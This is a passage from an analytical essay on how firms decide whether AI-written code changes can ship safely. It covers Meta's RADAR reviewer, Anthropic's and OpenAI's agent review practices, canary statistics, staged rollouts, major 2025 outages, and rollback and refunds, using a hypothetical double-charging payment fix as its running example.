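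Each RACER runbook also has a daily cap, which ranges from 10 diffs to 2,000 for runbooks with an established safety record. An approved bot diff waits for a set period before it lands (Meta's word for merging), and a person can still reject it while it waits. If a diff fails any of the checks, it goes to a human reviewer.

If a diff written by a person passes, its author may land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria to determine whether that review is necessary.

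Meta built the risk score before RADAR, for use in code freezes. These are periods such as Black Friday when Meta limits releases because many people are using its services and few engineers are available to repair them. According to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024), the release team originally decided which changes to hold back, but eventually there were too many. Meta then asked experts to list risky files and froze every diff that touched one, even if it changed only a comment. A statistical model replaced the list. It used about a dozen predictors, such as the number of files in the diff, the author's experience with them and whether the code belonged to a critical service. Abreu and colleagues also tested language models that read the change itself.

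It is unclear how well the predictors about authors apply to agents, because an agent may have edited a file a hundred times without retaining anything it learned from one edit to the next.

### What the incident rate shows

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs by the time of the paper and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. Compared with other diffs, those it reviewed had one third the rate of reverts and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. But RADAR takes on only diffs that already look safe, so their incident rate would be lower even if its reviews achieved nothing. The comparison therefore doesn't show that RADAR reviews code far better than people do.

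Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a model that flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Dividing each group's share of the incidents by its share of the diffs gives its incident rate relative to the average:

flagged diffs: 0.60 / 0.10 = 6 times the average

all other diffs: 0.40 / 0.90 ≈ 0.44 times the average

The flagged diffs are therefore 6 / 0.44 = 13.5 times as likely as the others to cause an incident, before RADAR has reviewed anything. A tool that left the flagged diffs to people and approved all the others without review could still have an incident rate 13.5 times lower than that of the diffs left to people.

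The 60% is only an example. Abreu and colleagues got less impressive results from Meta's past diffs, and the last column of this table repeats the calculation with their figures.

| Model | Share of diffs flagged | Share of incidents caught | Flagged diffs' incident rate compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example in the RADAR paper | 10% | 60% | 13.5 times |
| Statistical model, 2024 | 10% | 27.9% | 3.5 times |
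| Statistical model, 2024 | 50% | 84.6% | 5.5 times |
| Best language model, 2024 | 10% | about 42% | 6.6 times |
| Best language model, 2024 | 50% | about 89% | about 8 times |

The rows that flag half of all diffs are closest to RADAR's P50 limit. They suggest that the score alone could make the incident rate five to eight times lower. RADAR's stricter limits of P5 and P20 probably select even safer diffs. The eligibility rules lower the rate further by removing sensitive code, as does the AI reviewer's preference for chores such as deleting unused code. Together, these factors could explain most or all of the fiftyfold difference, but the published figures don't show how much.

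RADAR is meant to pick out changes that don't need a human reader, so this selection isn't a flaw. The low incident rate is good evidence that RADAR picks them well, which is most of what premise 2 claims, but it is poor evidence that the AI reviewer catches what a human would have caught or that RADAR would do as well with riskier diffs. Meta could test how the AI reviewer compares with humans by sending them a random half of the diffs that RADAR is ready to approve.

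Even a good risk ranking leaves some bad changes unread. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that about 5% of the changes that reach production at Amazon's Prime Video lead to a flagged incident. At that rate, 50 of every 1,000 changes are bad. If a model flags 100 of the 1,000 and catches 60% of the bad ones, 30 of the 100 changes that reviewers read are bad. That is a far better use of their time than reading all 1,000, where only one in 20 is bad, but the other 20 bad changes are among the 900 that nobody reads. If the model caught only 27.9% of the bad changes, as Meta's statistical model did, 36 of the 50 would go unread. Staged release and rollback then have to deal with them.

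The paper calculates both of RADAR's rates over all the diffs RADAR reviewed, including those it did not land, so they are not exactly the rates for diffs that landed without a human reader. According to a footnote, experts examined all the incidents by hand. The wording is unclear, but the experts seem to have thought that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. That would be important if true, although it's hard to judge what a reviewer would have noticed once you know what went wrong.

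Adams and colleagues give several caveats. Engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident, and they sometimes revert a diff only as a precaution. When several diffs land close together, the one that caused a problem can be hard to identify. Meta also counts some diffs as human-written even though people used AI to write them. The mix of eligible diffs changed during the rollout. Other companies may lack Meta's extensive automated tests and gradual releases.

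Adams and colleagues conclude that more diffs got through without any loss of safety after Meta relaxed one risk limit from P25 to P50. Both parts of this claim are hard to assess. The paper reports an approval rate of 60.31% after the change but no earlier rate for comparison, and its revert and incident ratios cover all 535,290 diffs together, so they can't show whether safety changed.

The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from publishing a diff to closing it, but a time can't fall by more than 100%. If the figure means that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, RADAR's took about 77% less time.

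### AI reviewers at Anthropic

Anthropic kept its human approvers, at least at first, when it added AI reviewers. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a tool that the company runs on nearly every pull request. Several agents search for bugs in parallel, check the findings to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. The tool can't approve a pull request, and Anthropic describes approval as "still a human call".

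The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the review tool. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect, though they may simply ignore findings they disagree with. The tool reports something in 84% of pull requests that change more than 1,000 lines, and in 31% of those that change fewer than 50. One single-line change looked routine but would have stopped a service from authenticating its users, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught the fault. A firm that skips review for short changes would miss faults like this.

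Anthropic has since let Claude, its AI model, approve some changes as well. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude now produces about 80% of the company's merged code and also reviews and merges some of it. The company sorts its code by risk, and some codebases still require a person's approval for every change. Elsewhere, Anthropic logs the reasons for each automated approval, and people review a sample weighted toward riskier changes.

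Reading a sample of changes after approval lets the firm estimate how often its automated approver is wrong, though it doesn't stop a bad change. Meta's incident ratio can't provide this estimate, because a faulty change may not cause an incident for months, or ever.

Anthropic also looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service. Clinton reports that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of them and missed the rest. Each of these bugs had already got past the checks in place at the time, so the current checks might catch a larger share of ordinary bugs. But Clinton says that the review agents can draw on records of past incidents, and he doesn't say whether Anthropic withheld those records during the test. If it didn't, the agents may have recognised the bugs they were supposed to find. He also doesn't report how many harmless changes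 the same checks would have blocked.

Clinton argues that several narrow reviewers are better than one general reviewer because they don't share biases and blind spots. That claim is probably too strong if the reviewers all run on the same model, since they may misread a change in the same way.

### Few gates and later correction

A firm can also approve nearly everything quickly and fix what turns out to be wrong. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that did this with a product for which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote all the code, including the tests and release tools. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later it had about a million lines of code and had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first, and later seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product, and a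 few outsiders were testing it.

Codex reviews its own changes, asks other agents to review them, and revises until those agents have no more objections. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and agents often merge their own. The repository has few checks that can block a merge. If a test fails intermittently, the team often runs it again later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that agents produce changes much faster than people can attend to them, so "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that produces changes more slowly.

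The approach created a clean-up problem because Codex copied patterns it found in the code, including bad ones. For a time, the engineers spent every Friday removing what they called "AI slop". They then wrote down fixed principles, and background agents now look for code that departs from them and open pull requests to correct it. Most of these pull requests can be reviewed in less than a minute and are merged automatically. The team also enforces strict rules about which parts of the program may depend on which others, so agents have less freedom than the small number of merge checks might suggest.

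Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, raises a more serious concern in *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the software design site martinfowler.com. She finds that the measures OpenAI describes are meant to keep the code's internal quality high and make it easy to maintain, but do not include "verification of functionality and behaviour", or checks that the product does what its users need. She also notes that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code.

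Her criticism is fair, although Lopopolo does describe Codex opening the application, reproducing a reported bug, recording a video of it and confirming that the fix works. But this is another case of an agent checking its own work, and he gives no figures for how often changes broke the product or how long the faults lasted. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows how well such a codebase will stay coherent over several years, and warns against assuming the method will work elsewhere without similar preparation.

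The policy depends on mistakes being easy to correct. In an internal tool they often are, since a colleague who finds a bug can report it and wait for a fix. At the shop, correcting the program doesn't refund customers it has already overcharged, and somebody first has to notice the overcharging. OpenAI's experience is therefore some evidence for light approval where faults are easy to see and repair, but very little for using it on payments.

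### Choosing a reader for the payment fix

Under a policy like Meta's, whether a person reviews the agent's fix depends largely on how the shop measures risk. The fix changes only a few lines, so a risk score based mainly on size would be low. If the score also reflected whether the code belongs to a critical service, it would be higher, perhaps high enough to send the fix to a person.

RADAR's AI reviewer might approve a change that makes the system wait longer for a payment request and then retry it. The reviewer treats improvements to error handling as safe, and this change looks very much like one. The reviewer is also supposed to reject changes to business logic that need human judgement. Sending a second request for money is arguably such a change, but the reviewer may classify it as an ordinary retry.

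A fixed rule is safer here. The shop can list the files that handle payments and require a person to approve any change to them, however small the change or low its score. Even a corrected comment in the payment code would then have to wait for approval, which is the same problem Meta had with its list of risky files. The delay is probably worth it for a few files that can take customers' money.

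The rule still needs to specify which person approves the change. A reviewer who sees two tidy edits and passing tests may approve the fix in a minute, while an engineer who has worked with payment providers is more likely to ask what happens if the provider takes the money and its confirmation gets lost. The shop should make that engineer the code owner for payments and limit her routine work so she has time for such questions.

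## Releasing a change in stages

Once the payment fix has passed its tests and somebody has approved it, the shop installs it on the machines that serve customers. Premise 3 is that a staged release reveals harm while few users are exposed to it. This only works if the stages keep the change away from most customers and some measurement shows the harm before the next stage begins.

### Ways to limit exposure

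Companies use several methods of staged release, often in combination.

| Method | What the firm does | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Canary | Sends a small share of traffic to the new version and compares the results with the old version's | How many users meet a fault before anyone decides whether to continue |
| Percentage rollout | Raises the share in steps | How quickly that number grows |
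| Region-by-region rollout | Installs the new version in one group of data centres after another | How far a fault spreads geographically |
| Blue-green deployment | Keeps two complete copies of the system, installs the new version on the idle copy, then switches all traffic to it | How long a fault lasts, because the old copy is still running |
| Feature flag | Installs the new code switched off, then turns it on for chosen users | Who runs the new code, wherever it is installed |

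Unlike the other methods, blue-green deployment moves every user to the new version at once. Operators can quickly return to the old version, but they get no early warning of problems.

The pace of staged releases varies a good deal between companies. According to the blogger paddo's *The Rollback Is the Product* (2026), the hosting company Vercel releases a change to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, waiting six hours at each step. Amazon starts with a single machine and takes most of a week to release a change everywhere.

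On Vercel's schedule, the payment fix would charge about 11 customers twice in the first stage, then 22, 54 and 108 in later stages, or about 194 in 24 hours. Releasing it to everyone immediately would charge 864 customers twice in the same period. If nobody notices the fault that day, the staged release spares about 670 customers, but the faulty fix then goes to everyone.

A 1% canary doesn't always limit the harm to 1% of users. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, point out that engineers designed canaries, blue-green deployment and feature flags for stateless web services, which keep nothing from one request to the next. A checkout keeps a lot of data between requests, and if the new version writes a damaged record to the shared database, a customer on the old version may run into it.

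Qin and colleagues, who work on robots, add a step called shadow deployment. The new version receives copies of real inputs, but the system doesn't carry out its decisions. In their simulated robot arm, this exposed 40% of the faults that an isolated test had missed. It wouldn't help with the double charge, because a shadow copy of the checkout never sends charges to the real payment provider.

Changes to code that many programs share are also harder to release safely. Uber analysed 500,000 commits and found that 1.4% affected more than 100 of its services and 0.3% affected more than 1,000. Even if each service releases the change cautiously, it may watch only its own measurements, so a fault in a less closely monitored service can go undetected.

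### How an automated canary analysis decides

Suppose the shop sends 1% of its checkouts, or 10 a second, to machines running the new version. It sends another 1% to a control group of freshly started machines running the old version. Both groups run at the same time of day and use the same slow payment provider, so neither factor can explain a difference between them. The shop randomly assigns customers rather than individual requests, so that someone who reloads the page stays in the same group.

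If the shop instead compared the canary with the machines handling the other 99% of its traffic, the result could be misleading. Those machines have been running for days and have stored many recent results to reuse, so they may be faster for reasons unrelated to the change.

Before the canary starts, the shop chooses its metrics and decides which changes would be bad, such as a rise in failed checkouts, response time or memory use, or a fall in completed orders. The analysis software collects these numbers from both groups and tests whether the canary is worse by more than chance would explain. If so, it stops the release and sends the canary's customers back to the old version. Otherwise, it promotes the new version to the next stage. Google and Netflix jointly released Kayenta, a free tool for this kind of analysis, which the trade site DevOps.com describes in *Google Taps Netflix for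 Open Source Canary Analysis*.

Adding metrics, like adding tests, catches more faults but also blocks more good changes. If each of 20 independent metrics has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of harmless changes (1 − 0.95²⁰) would fail at least one. A firm therefore has to choose a few metrics that matter or require stronger evidence before any one metric blocks a change.

The payment fix would do well in this analysis even though it charges customers twice. The new version looks better than the old one on every metric except response time. Fewer checkouts fail and more orders go through, although some customers wait a little longer.

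### How many requests a canary needs

The standard formula for comparing two error rates gives the number of requests that each group needs:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old version's error rate and p₂ is the higher rate that the shop wants to detect. The value z_α sets the risk of stopping a harmless change, and 1.645 corresponds to 5% in a one-sided test, which looks only for a rise. The value z_β sets the power, meaning the chance of detecting the rise if it is real, and 0.842 corresponds to 80%. For a rise in failed checkouts from 0.1% to 0.2%:

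n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 18,500

At 10 requests a second, the canary needs 31 minutes. During that time, the worse version causes about 19 extra failed checkouts, while a full release would cause about 1,850. This is how premise 3 is meant to apply, although the canary misses the rise in failures one time in five.

The required number grows quickly as the harm gets smaller:

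| Rise in failed checkouts | Requests per group | Time for a 1% canary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.5% | about 2,300 | 4 minutes |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 18,500 | 31 minutes |
| 0.1% to 0.11% | about 1.3 million | 36 hours |

The double charge happens in only 1 request in 100,000, so the 31-minute canary has about a 17% chance of producing even one. The number of requests needed for a 95% chance comes from

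1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ = 0.95

which gives n ≈ 300,000, or 8.3 hours for a 1% canary.

To detect double charges, the shop has to count the right thing. It might look for customers who pay the same amount twice within ten minutes, but some people intentionally order the same thing twice. If 1 checkout in 10,000 is a legitimate repeat, the fault raises the rate of repeat payments from 10 to 11 per 100,000 checkouts. Detecting that increase takes about 13 million requests per group, or 15 days.

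Comparing total charges with total orders wouldn't work either. When a confirmation got lost under the old version, the customer paid once and got no order. Under the new version, the customer pays twice and gets one order. Both cases leave one more charge than orders, so the difference between the totals is the same.

The shop has to count checkouts with more than one charge. The old version sends only one request per checkout, so its count is always zero, and a single case in the canary is enough to stop the release. With this metric, a larger canary finds the fault sooner. The first double charge comes after an average of 100,000 canary checkouts, which takes 2.8 hours at 1% of traffic and 17 minutes at 10%. But if the new version rejected every card, a 10% canary would turn away ten times as many customers each minute as a 1% canary.

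### Checking early without more false alarms

Engineers don't want to wait half an hour to stop an obviously broken version, so they look at the results as they come in. Each look adds another chance that random variation will cross the limit. If the shop tests every half hour's data separately at the 5% level, it tests a harmless change 16 times in eight hours, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%.

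Testing all the data collected so far raises the false alarm rate more slowly, because successive results share most of their data. The rate still reaches about 13% after five equally spaced looks and 17% after ten, and if the looks continue long enough, a harmless change will eventually trigger an alarm.

A sequential test keeps the overall false alarm rate below a chosen limit no matter how often people check the results. The classic version, the sequential probability ratio test, keeps a running score of how much better the data fit a bad version than a good one. Suppose the shop knows that the old version fails 0.1% of the time and wants to catch a rate of 0.2%. The score starts at 1. Each failure doubles it, because failures are twice as likely at 0.2%, and each success multiplies it by 0.998/0.999, because successes are slightly less likely.

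If the change is harmless, the score stays at 1 on average, and a score with this property has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The shop can therefore check after every request, stop the canary when the score reaches 20, and keep the risk of a false alarm at or below 5%. Five failures in the first 470 checkouts would be enough:

2⁵ × (0.998/0.999)⁴⁶⁵ ≈ 20.1

At 10 checkouts a second, the canary stops after 47 seconds. A small rise takes much longer to detect, and a sequential test may then need more data than a test with a fixed end. The same idea works for comparing the canary with a control group, but the formulas are more complicated because the shop also has to estimate the control group's error rate.

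*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019), from Uber, uses a variant of this test to monitor new features and alert their developers. A second algorithm sets the timing and size of each new stage, so healthy features advance quickly without someone approving each step.

Netflix also monitors its canaries continuously and can stop them automatically. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) explains that Netflix's tests compare whole distributions as well as averages. This helps when, for example, a new version makes films start faster on most televisions but much slower on old ones, and the average barely changes. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shows, on data from a streaming canary, that adjusting statistically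 for known differences between devices shortens the test further.

### Finding the faulty change among hundreds

These methods are simplest when only one change is being tested. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had more than 300 rollouts every day, and about 45% of its clusters (groups of machines) received several in the same day. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Microsoft built to decide which rollout, if any, had caused a fault.

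An Azure change goes through environments called Stage, Canary and Pilot before it reaches production. It then goes to a lightly used region, a busier one, half of the region pairs, and finally the other half. Throughout, Gandalf uses the previous 30 days to forecast how often each type of fault should occur, and investigates when the count is more than four standard deviations from the forecast.

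To find the cause, Gandalf counts each fault as a vote against every change made to the machine before the fault. A fault that came before a change counts in that change's favour. A vote against a change has a weight of 8 if the fault appeared within an hour of the change, and the weight falls to 4, 2 and 1 for longer periods.

Gandalf then checks what share of the faulty machines had received each suspected change, and drops any change below 80%. For example, if 50 machines show the fault, and 48 of them had received change A while 20 had received change B, Gandalf keeps A (96%) as a suspect and drops B (40%). Finally, a statistical model determines whether to stop the rollout, based on how many machines, clusters and customers the fault affects.

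Li and colleagues measure Gandalf's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall, the share of bad rollouts that it catches. In Azure's data plane, the software on the machines that run customers' programs, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in 2018 with a precision of 92.4%. The paper reports a recall of 100%, but this means only that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage. Gandalf could have missed bad rollouts that did less damage.

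The control plane consists of the services that create and manage customers' machines. There, Gandalf judged more than 1,200 regional deployments and raised 39 alarms. Two were false, and it missed two real problems. By the usual definitions,

precision = 37 / 39 ≈ 94.9%

recall = 37 / (37 + 2) ≈ 94.9%

The paper reports the same precision but a recall of 99.8%. That figure is close to the share of approved deployments that were actually fine, which is a different measure and easier to score well on. Catching 37 of 39 known problems is still good evidence for premise 3, and it comes from a very large system in daily use.

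Gandalf also needs time to detect some faults. Its quick analysis takes about five minutes and catches faults that appear within an hour. A slower analysis takes about three hours and covers the previous 30 days. An eight-hour canary would have missed the fault in one update to a network program, which crashed machines between 24 and 72 hours after installation. The update's new driver conflicted with old firmware, the software built into the network hardware.

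In another case, Gandalf stopped an update in the Canary regions because errors had appeared in a different service. The team behind the update said from experience that it hadn't caused the errors, and the release manager overrode the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again in the Pilot regions, and this time the team investigated and found that the update was the cause. By the time customers there reported problems, the team had deployed a fix.

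Gandalf can also attribute a failure to the wrong change. In one case, a faulty update deleted a folder but caused no immediate problems. A customer's operating system update later failed because it needed that folder, and Gandalf attributed the failure to the later update.

Gandalf detected data-plane problems and stopped 99.2% of them before they reached production. Most of these problems produce obvious signals, such as crashes, restarts and failed requests, but the double charge produces none of these signals.

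### Configuration and data that skip the stages

Two large outages in 2025 happened at companies that release code in stages. Neither company attributed its outage to AI. In both cases, data spread to the whole network within minutes and triggered a fault that the staged release of code had not revealed.

Google Cloud's outage began in Service Control, the program that checks whether each incoming request is authorised and within the customer's quota. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), published by Ventrata, a customer whose checkout had trouble during the outage, reproduces Google's incident report. On 29 May 2025, Google added a new type of quota check and released the code region by region. Nothing went wrong, because the faulty part of the code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout.

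On 12 June, someone added a quota policy with blank fields. Google copies these policies around the world almost instantly, so every region had it within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, and Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again in each region. Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within 40. Recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in the largest regions, because so many restarting programs contacted the same database at once that they overloaded it.

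Google's claim that a feature flag would have led it to catch the fault in staging, its test environment, seems optimistic. Turning the new check on for a few internal projects would have exposed the fault only if one of them had a policy with blank fields. The flag would have helped more if Google had still been turning the check on gradually when the bad policy arrived, because most regions would not have been running the faulty code. Google's other commitment, to spread such data gradually and leave time to detect problems, addresses the cause more directly.

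The payment fix could also cause an overload like the one during recovery. If the provider slows down while 1% of the shop's checkouts use the new version, their retries add almost nothing to its load. After a full release, every checkout that times out sends a second request to the already slow provider. A 1% canary can't show this effect, which is a good reason to continue the analysis at 25% and 50%.

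Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025 that began with a change to database permissions (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers were introducing the change gradually. Every five minutes, a program queried the database to produce a file that helps Cloudflare recognise automated visitors, or bots. When the query ran on a part of the database that had the new permissions, it returned duplicate rows, and the file more than doubled in length. The software on Cloudflare's machines had room for 200 entries and normally used about 60. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed.

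The database change went out in stages, but the file went to the whole network each time. The staging made the problem harder to diagnose. The query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file if it ran on an updated part of the database and a good one if it ran on an older part, so the network kept failing and recovering. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack, partly because the company's separately hosted status page happened to go down too. Errors started at about 11:20, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

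Cloudflare had a reason to send the file everywhere quickly, since its customers need protection that keeps up with changes in bot behavior. But the bad file crashed the software as soon as it loaded, so trying each new file on a few machines for a minute would probably have caught it. Cloudflare has since built Snapstone, a system that by default releases configuration changes gradually, with health monitoring and automatic rollback.

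A similar failure occurred in February 2026, when a configuration change to the safety filter used by Google's Gemini models disrupted all of them on its Vertex AI platform for 1 hour and 58 minutes. Google Cloud (2026) promised to add mandatory validation checkpoints to its rollouts. Companies that let agents edit configuration need such checkpoints too.

### More changes than the stages can hold

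Agents also start far more releases than people did. Vercel's chief executive said in June 2026 that agents triggered more than half of the platform's six million daily deployments, up from less than 3% six months earlier. As paddo notes, the total includes previews that customers never see.

If the shop releases 1,000 changes a day and each needs a 31-minute canary, about 22 canaries are running at any moment. Each takes 1% of the shop's traffic, so together they take about 22%. If each canary ran for 8.3 hours to give the double charge a chance to appear, about 347 would have to run at once. They would need more than three times the shop's traffic, so most changes would have to wait.

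False alarms also grow with the number of changes. At the 5% level, 1,000 harmless changes a day produce about 50 false alarms on a single metric. Reducing that to one a day requires a 0.1% level, which raises z_α to 3.09 and lengthens the canary from 31 minutes to 77. The shop then has about 54 canaries running at once.

The shop can shorten the queue by releasing changes in bundles. If a bundle of 20 fails, the shop knows only that at least one of the 20 is bad. It can keep splitting the bundle in half and testing again until it finds a bad change, but this can take five more canaries, which together run for more than two and a half hours.

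The shop can also let canaries overlap. With a feature flag for each change, it can assign customers to each change independently, then compare customers who have change A with those who don't. The effects of the other changes average out between the two groups. But this works poorly for two changes that are harmful only together. If each is on for 1% of customers, only 1 checkout in 10,000 has both, or about 190 in 31 minutes.

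One such combination caused Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that directs web traffic, to fail for eight and a half hours in October 2025, even though its engineers used staged rollout. According to paddo, two versions of the control software had processed the same valid customer settings, and the result triggered a hidden bug. Microsoft had no test that covered both versions together. Every staged rollout runs old and new versions side by side for a while, so a firm with hundreds of overlapping rollouts has a very large number of untested combinations.

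### Adaptive progressive rollouts

Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google expect standard canaries and soak times, the fixed waits between stages, to become bottlenecks as agents write more code. They propose "Adaptive Progressive Rollouts", in which sensitive automated tests continuously check a system's health and the rollout moves as fast as the results justify. They want the same approach for programs that produce data, so that a bad file doesn't reach the systems that depend on it. Such a check could have helped Cloudflare in November 2025.

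They publish no algorithm or results. The best evidence for the idea comes from the older systems above, which already contain parts of it. Zhao, Liu and Deb's framework adjusts the size and timing of its stages, Netflix's tests stop a bad canary early, and Gandalf cut the time to deploy across Azure by more than half. But these systems date from before agents wrote much of the code, and none of the three studies measures what happens when the number of changes increases several-fold.

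Li and colleagues observe that even if Gandalf could process data instantly, it would still have to wait for enough evidence to accumulate. Better statistical methods can shorten that wait for a fault that affects 1 checkout in 500, but they can't detect a double charge before one has happened.

Some harm takes even longer to appear. Anthropic traced several weeks of complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code, to three changes, one of which was an instruction to write less. Its internal tests had found no decline. In its April 2026 account, which paddo quotes, the company promised to add soak periods and gradual rollouts for such changes. Engineers at another AI company expect such waits to become a bottleneck. Both may be right, since a subtle loss of quality may take weeks to detect, whereas a crash shows up in seconds.

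Google does have a tool, Detectr, for finding harm that ordinary monitoring misses. It uses a language model to sort through support requests, forum posts and social media, and groups related complaints into reports of possible outages. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that earlier detection has spared customers hundreds of hours of disruption in total. A tool like this might eventually detect the double charges, but a 1% canary causes only eight or nine a day, and many of the affected customers won't notice until they read their card statements. An adaptive rollout based on the payment fix's falling error rate would have released the fix to everyone by then, probably sooner than a fixed schedule would have.

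## Undoing a change

Suppose the shop releases the payment fix to everyone, and three days later an engineer learns from complaints that it charges some customers twice. Premise 4 is that the shop can undo the harm. The engineer can roll back to the earlier version of the program. She can compensate for an effect she can't remove, for example by refunding the second charge. Or she can fix forward, which means keeping the new version and releasing another change to repair it.

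A rollback also brings back the old version's faults, so more customers would see errors again, and some would pay and get no order.

### Degrees of reversibility

How much a firm can undo depends on what the change affected.

| What the change affected | How the firm goes back | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Code that keeps nothing between requests | Reinstall the previous version | Little beyond the requests that already failed |
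| Configuration, such as a time limit | Restore the old setting | Whatever the system did under the new setting |
| Database structure | Reverse the alteration, if the old program can still read the data | Data that the new version wrote in the new form |
| Deleted or overwritten data | Restore a copy | A gap covering everything since the copy |
| The world outside, through payments or emails | Compensate with a refund or a correction | The original payment or email |

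The payment fix belongs in two of these rows. Its code takes minutes to remove, but while it runs, it moves money out of people's bank accounts. A firm that looks only at which files a change edits would underestimate how hard the fix is to undo.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to write that state back, and nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it. Posting a public message doesn't meet the last condition, even if the agent later deletes it, because people may have read it.

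They applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can call. In their draft labels, 333 of the tools change nothing, and 115 of the other 203 make irreversible changes. But the labels are hard to get right. Sufi reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools. Only 75 of those ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were more severe. The review wasn't independent, since Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved ratings that an AI model had suggested. Still, a firm that lets agents freely use any tool labeled "restorable" should expect some of its labels to understate how hard a change is to undo.

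### How much harm a rollback prevents

A simple model separates the harm that a rollback stops from the harm it leaves behind:

harm = c × f × v × (t_d + t_r) + L

The number of requests that go wrong is f × v × (t_d + t_r), where f is the share of requests that go wrong, v is the number of requests per second that reach the new version, t_d is the time to detect the fault, and t_r is the time to restore the old version. Each of these requests has a cost c while the fault is running, and L is the cost that remains after the old version is back.

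The table compares the double charge with a more obvious fault that makes one checkout in ten fail. Both affect all of the shop's 1,000 checkouts a second.

| Fault | Time to detect | Time to restore | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checkout in 10 fails | 1 minute | 30 minutes | 186,000 |
| One checkout in 10 fails | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 36,000 |
| One checkout in 100,000 charges twice | 3 days | 30 minutes | 2,610 |
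| One checkout in 100,000 charges twice | 3 days | 5 minutes | 2,595 |

A faster rollback prevents 150,000 failed checkouts but only 15 double charges, because nearly all the double charges happen before anyone knows about them. Limiting the traffic prevents more of the double charges. If the fix had still been in a 1% canary, the same three days would have produced about 26 double charges.

The time to restore ends when customers can use the system again. This may be long after an engineer switches off the faulty code, as it was in the largest regions during Google Cloud's June 2025 outage.

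L is small for the failed checkouts, since most customers can try again, but it is most of the harm from the double charges. If the average order is £60, the shop owes its customers about £155,700, and the rollback doesn't reduce that debt.

### Refunding the double charges

To refund the customers who were charged twice, the shop first has to find them. Its own records show one successful payment per order, so it has to get the payment provider's list of charges and look for orders with two. It also has to leave out customers whose banks have already reversed the second charge, or they will get their money back twice.

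A refund is also a payment request, so its confirmation can get lost. If 1 in 100,000 confirmations is lost, the chance of losing at least one in 2,595 refunds is under 3%, but it is higher when the provider's service is unreliable. If the shop asks an agent to issue the refunds and the agent retries whenever it gets no confirmation, some customers may be refunded twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) had each agent do the same office task twice, once normally and once with a fault in which the remote service carried out the request but the confirmation never arrived. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the confirmation was lost, they completed only 46.7% of the tasks they had completed normally.

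Agents that simply retried an action duplicated it in 53.3% of all trials. They charged for a subscription renewal twice in 60% of trials and sent a wire transfer twice in 35%. Attaching a unique label, called an idempotency key, to each request reduced both figures to zero. But a label works only if the receiving service checks it. In five tasks where neither the service nor its database blocked repeats, all 400 trials with labels still produced a duplicate.

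The main experiment used two small open models, so its percentages probably overstate how often a stronger agent would make this mistake. But Sah and colleagues found a similar gap between normal and faulty runs with commercial models. Even with a stronger model, a missing response doesn't show whether the payment went through, so the agent has to check with the provider before trying again.

The shop can stop new double charges within minutes of noticing them and refund every customer in full, but that doesn't undo all the harm done in the meantime. A customer who was short of money may have missed a rent payment because of the second charge, and the shop may never hear about it. Premise 4 is therefore too strong for payments.

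### Preparing to go back

A firm can return only to a state it has saved. Saving old versions of code is fairly easy. The shop numbers each release and stores the old ones, so it can reinstall any of them without rebuilding. Switching off a feature flag is quicker and more precise than reinstalling a release. If the retry has its own flag, an engineer can turn off the retry in seconds and keep the harmless longer wait.

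AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends that a team designate a known good version to roll back to, since the previous release may have gone out only an hour earlier and not yet been shown to work reliably. It also recommends automating the rollback, restoring that version in under five minutes, and rehearsing the procedure every quarter, because a rollback that nobody has run for six months may not work.

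AWS wrote this advice for changes to an agent's prompts and permissions, but the same reasoning applies to ordinary code. With agents, though, restoring the old prompt doesn't undo the changes the agent made while following the bad one, so the firm has to find those changes and check them separately.

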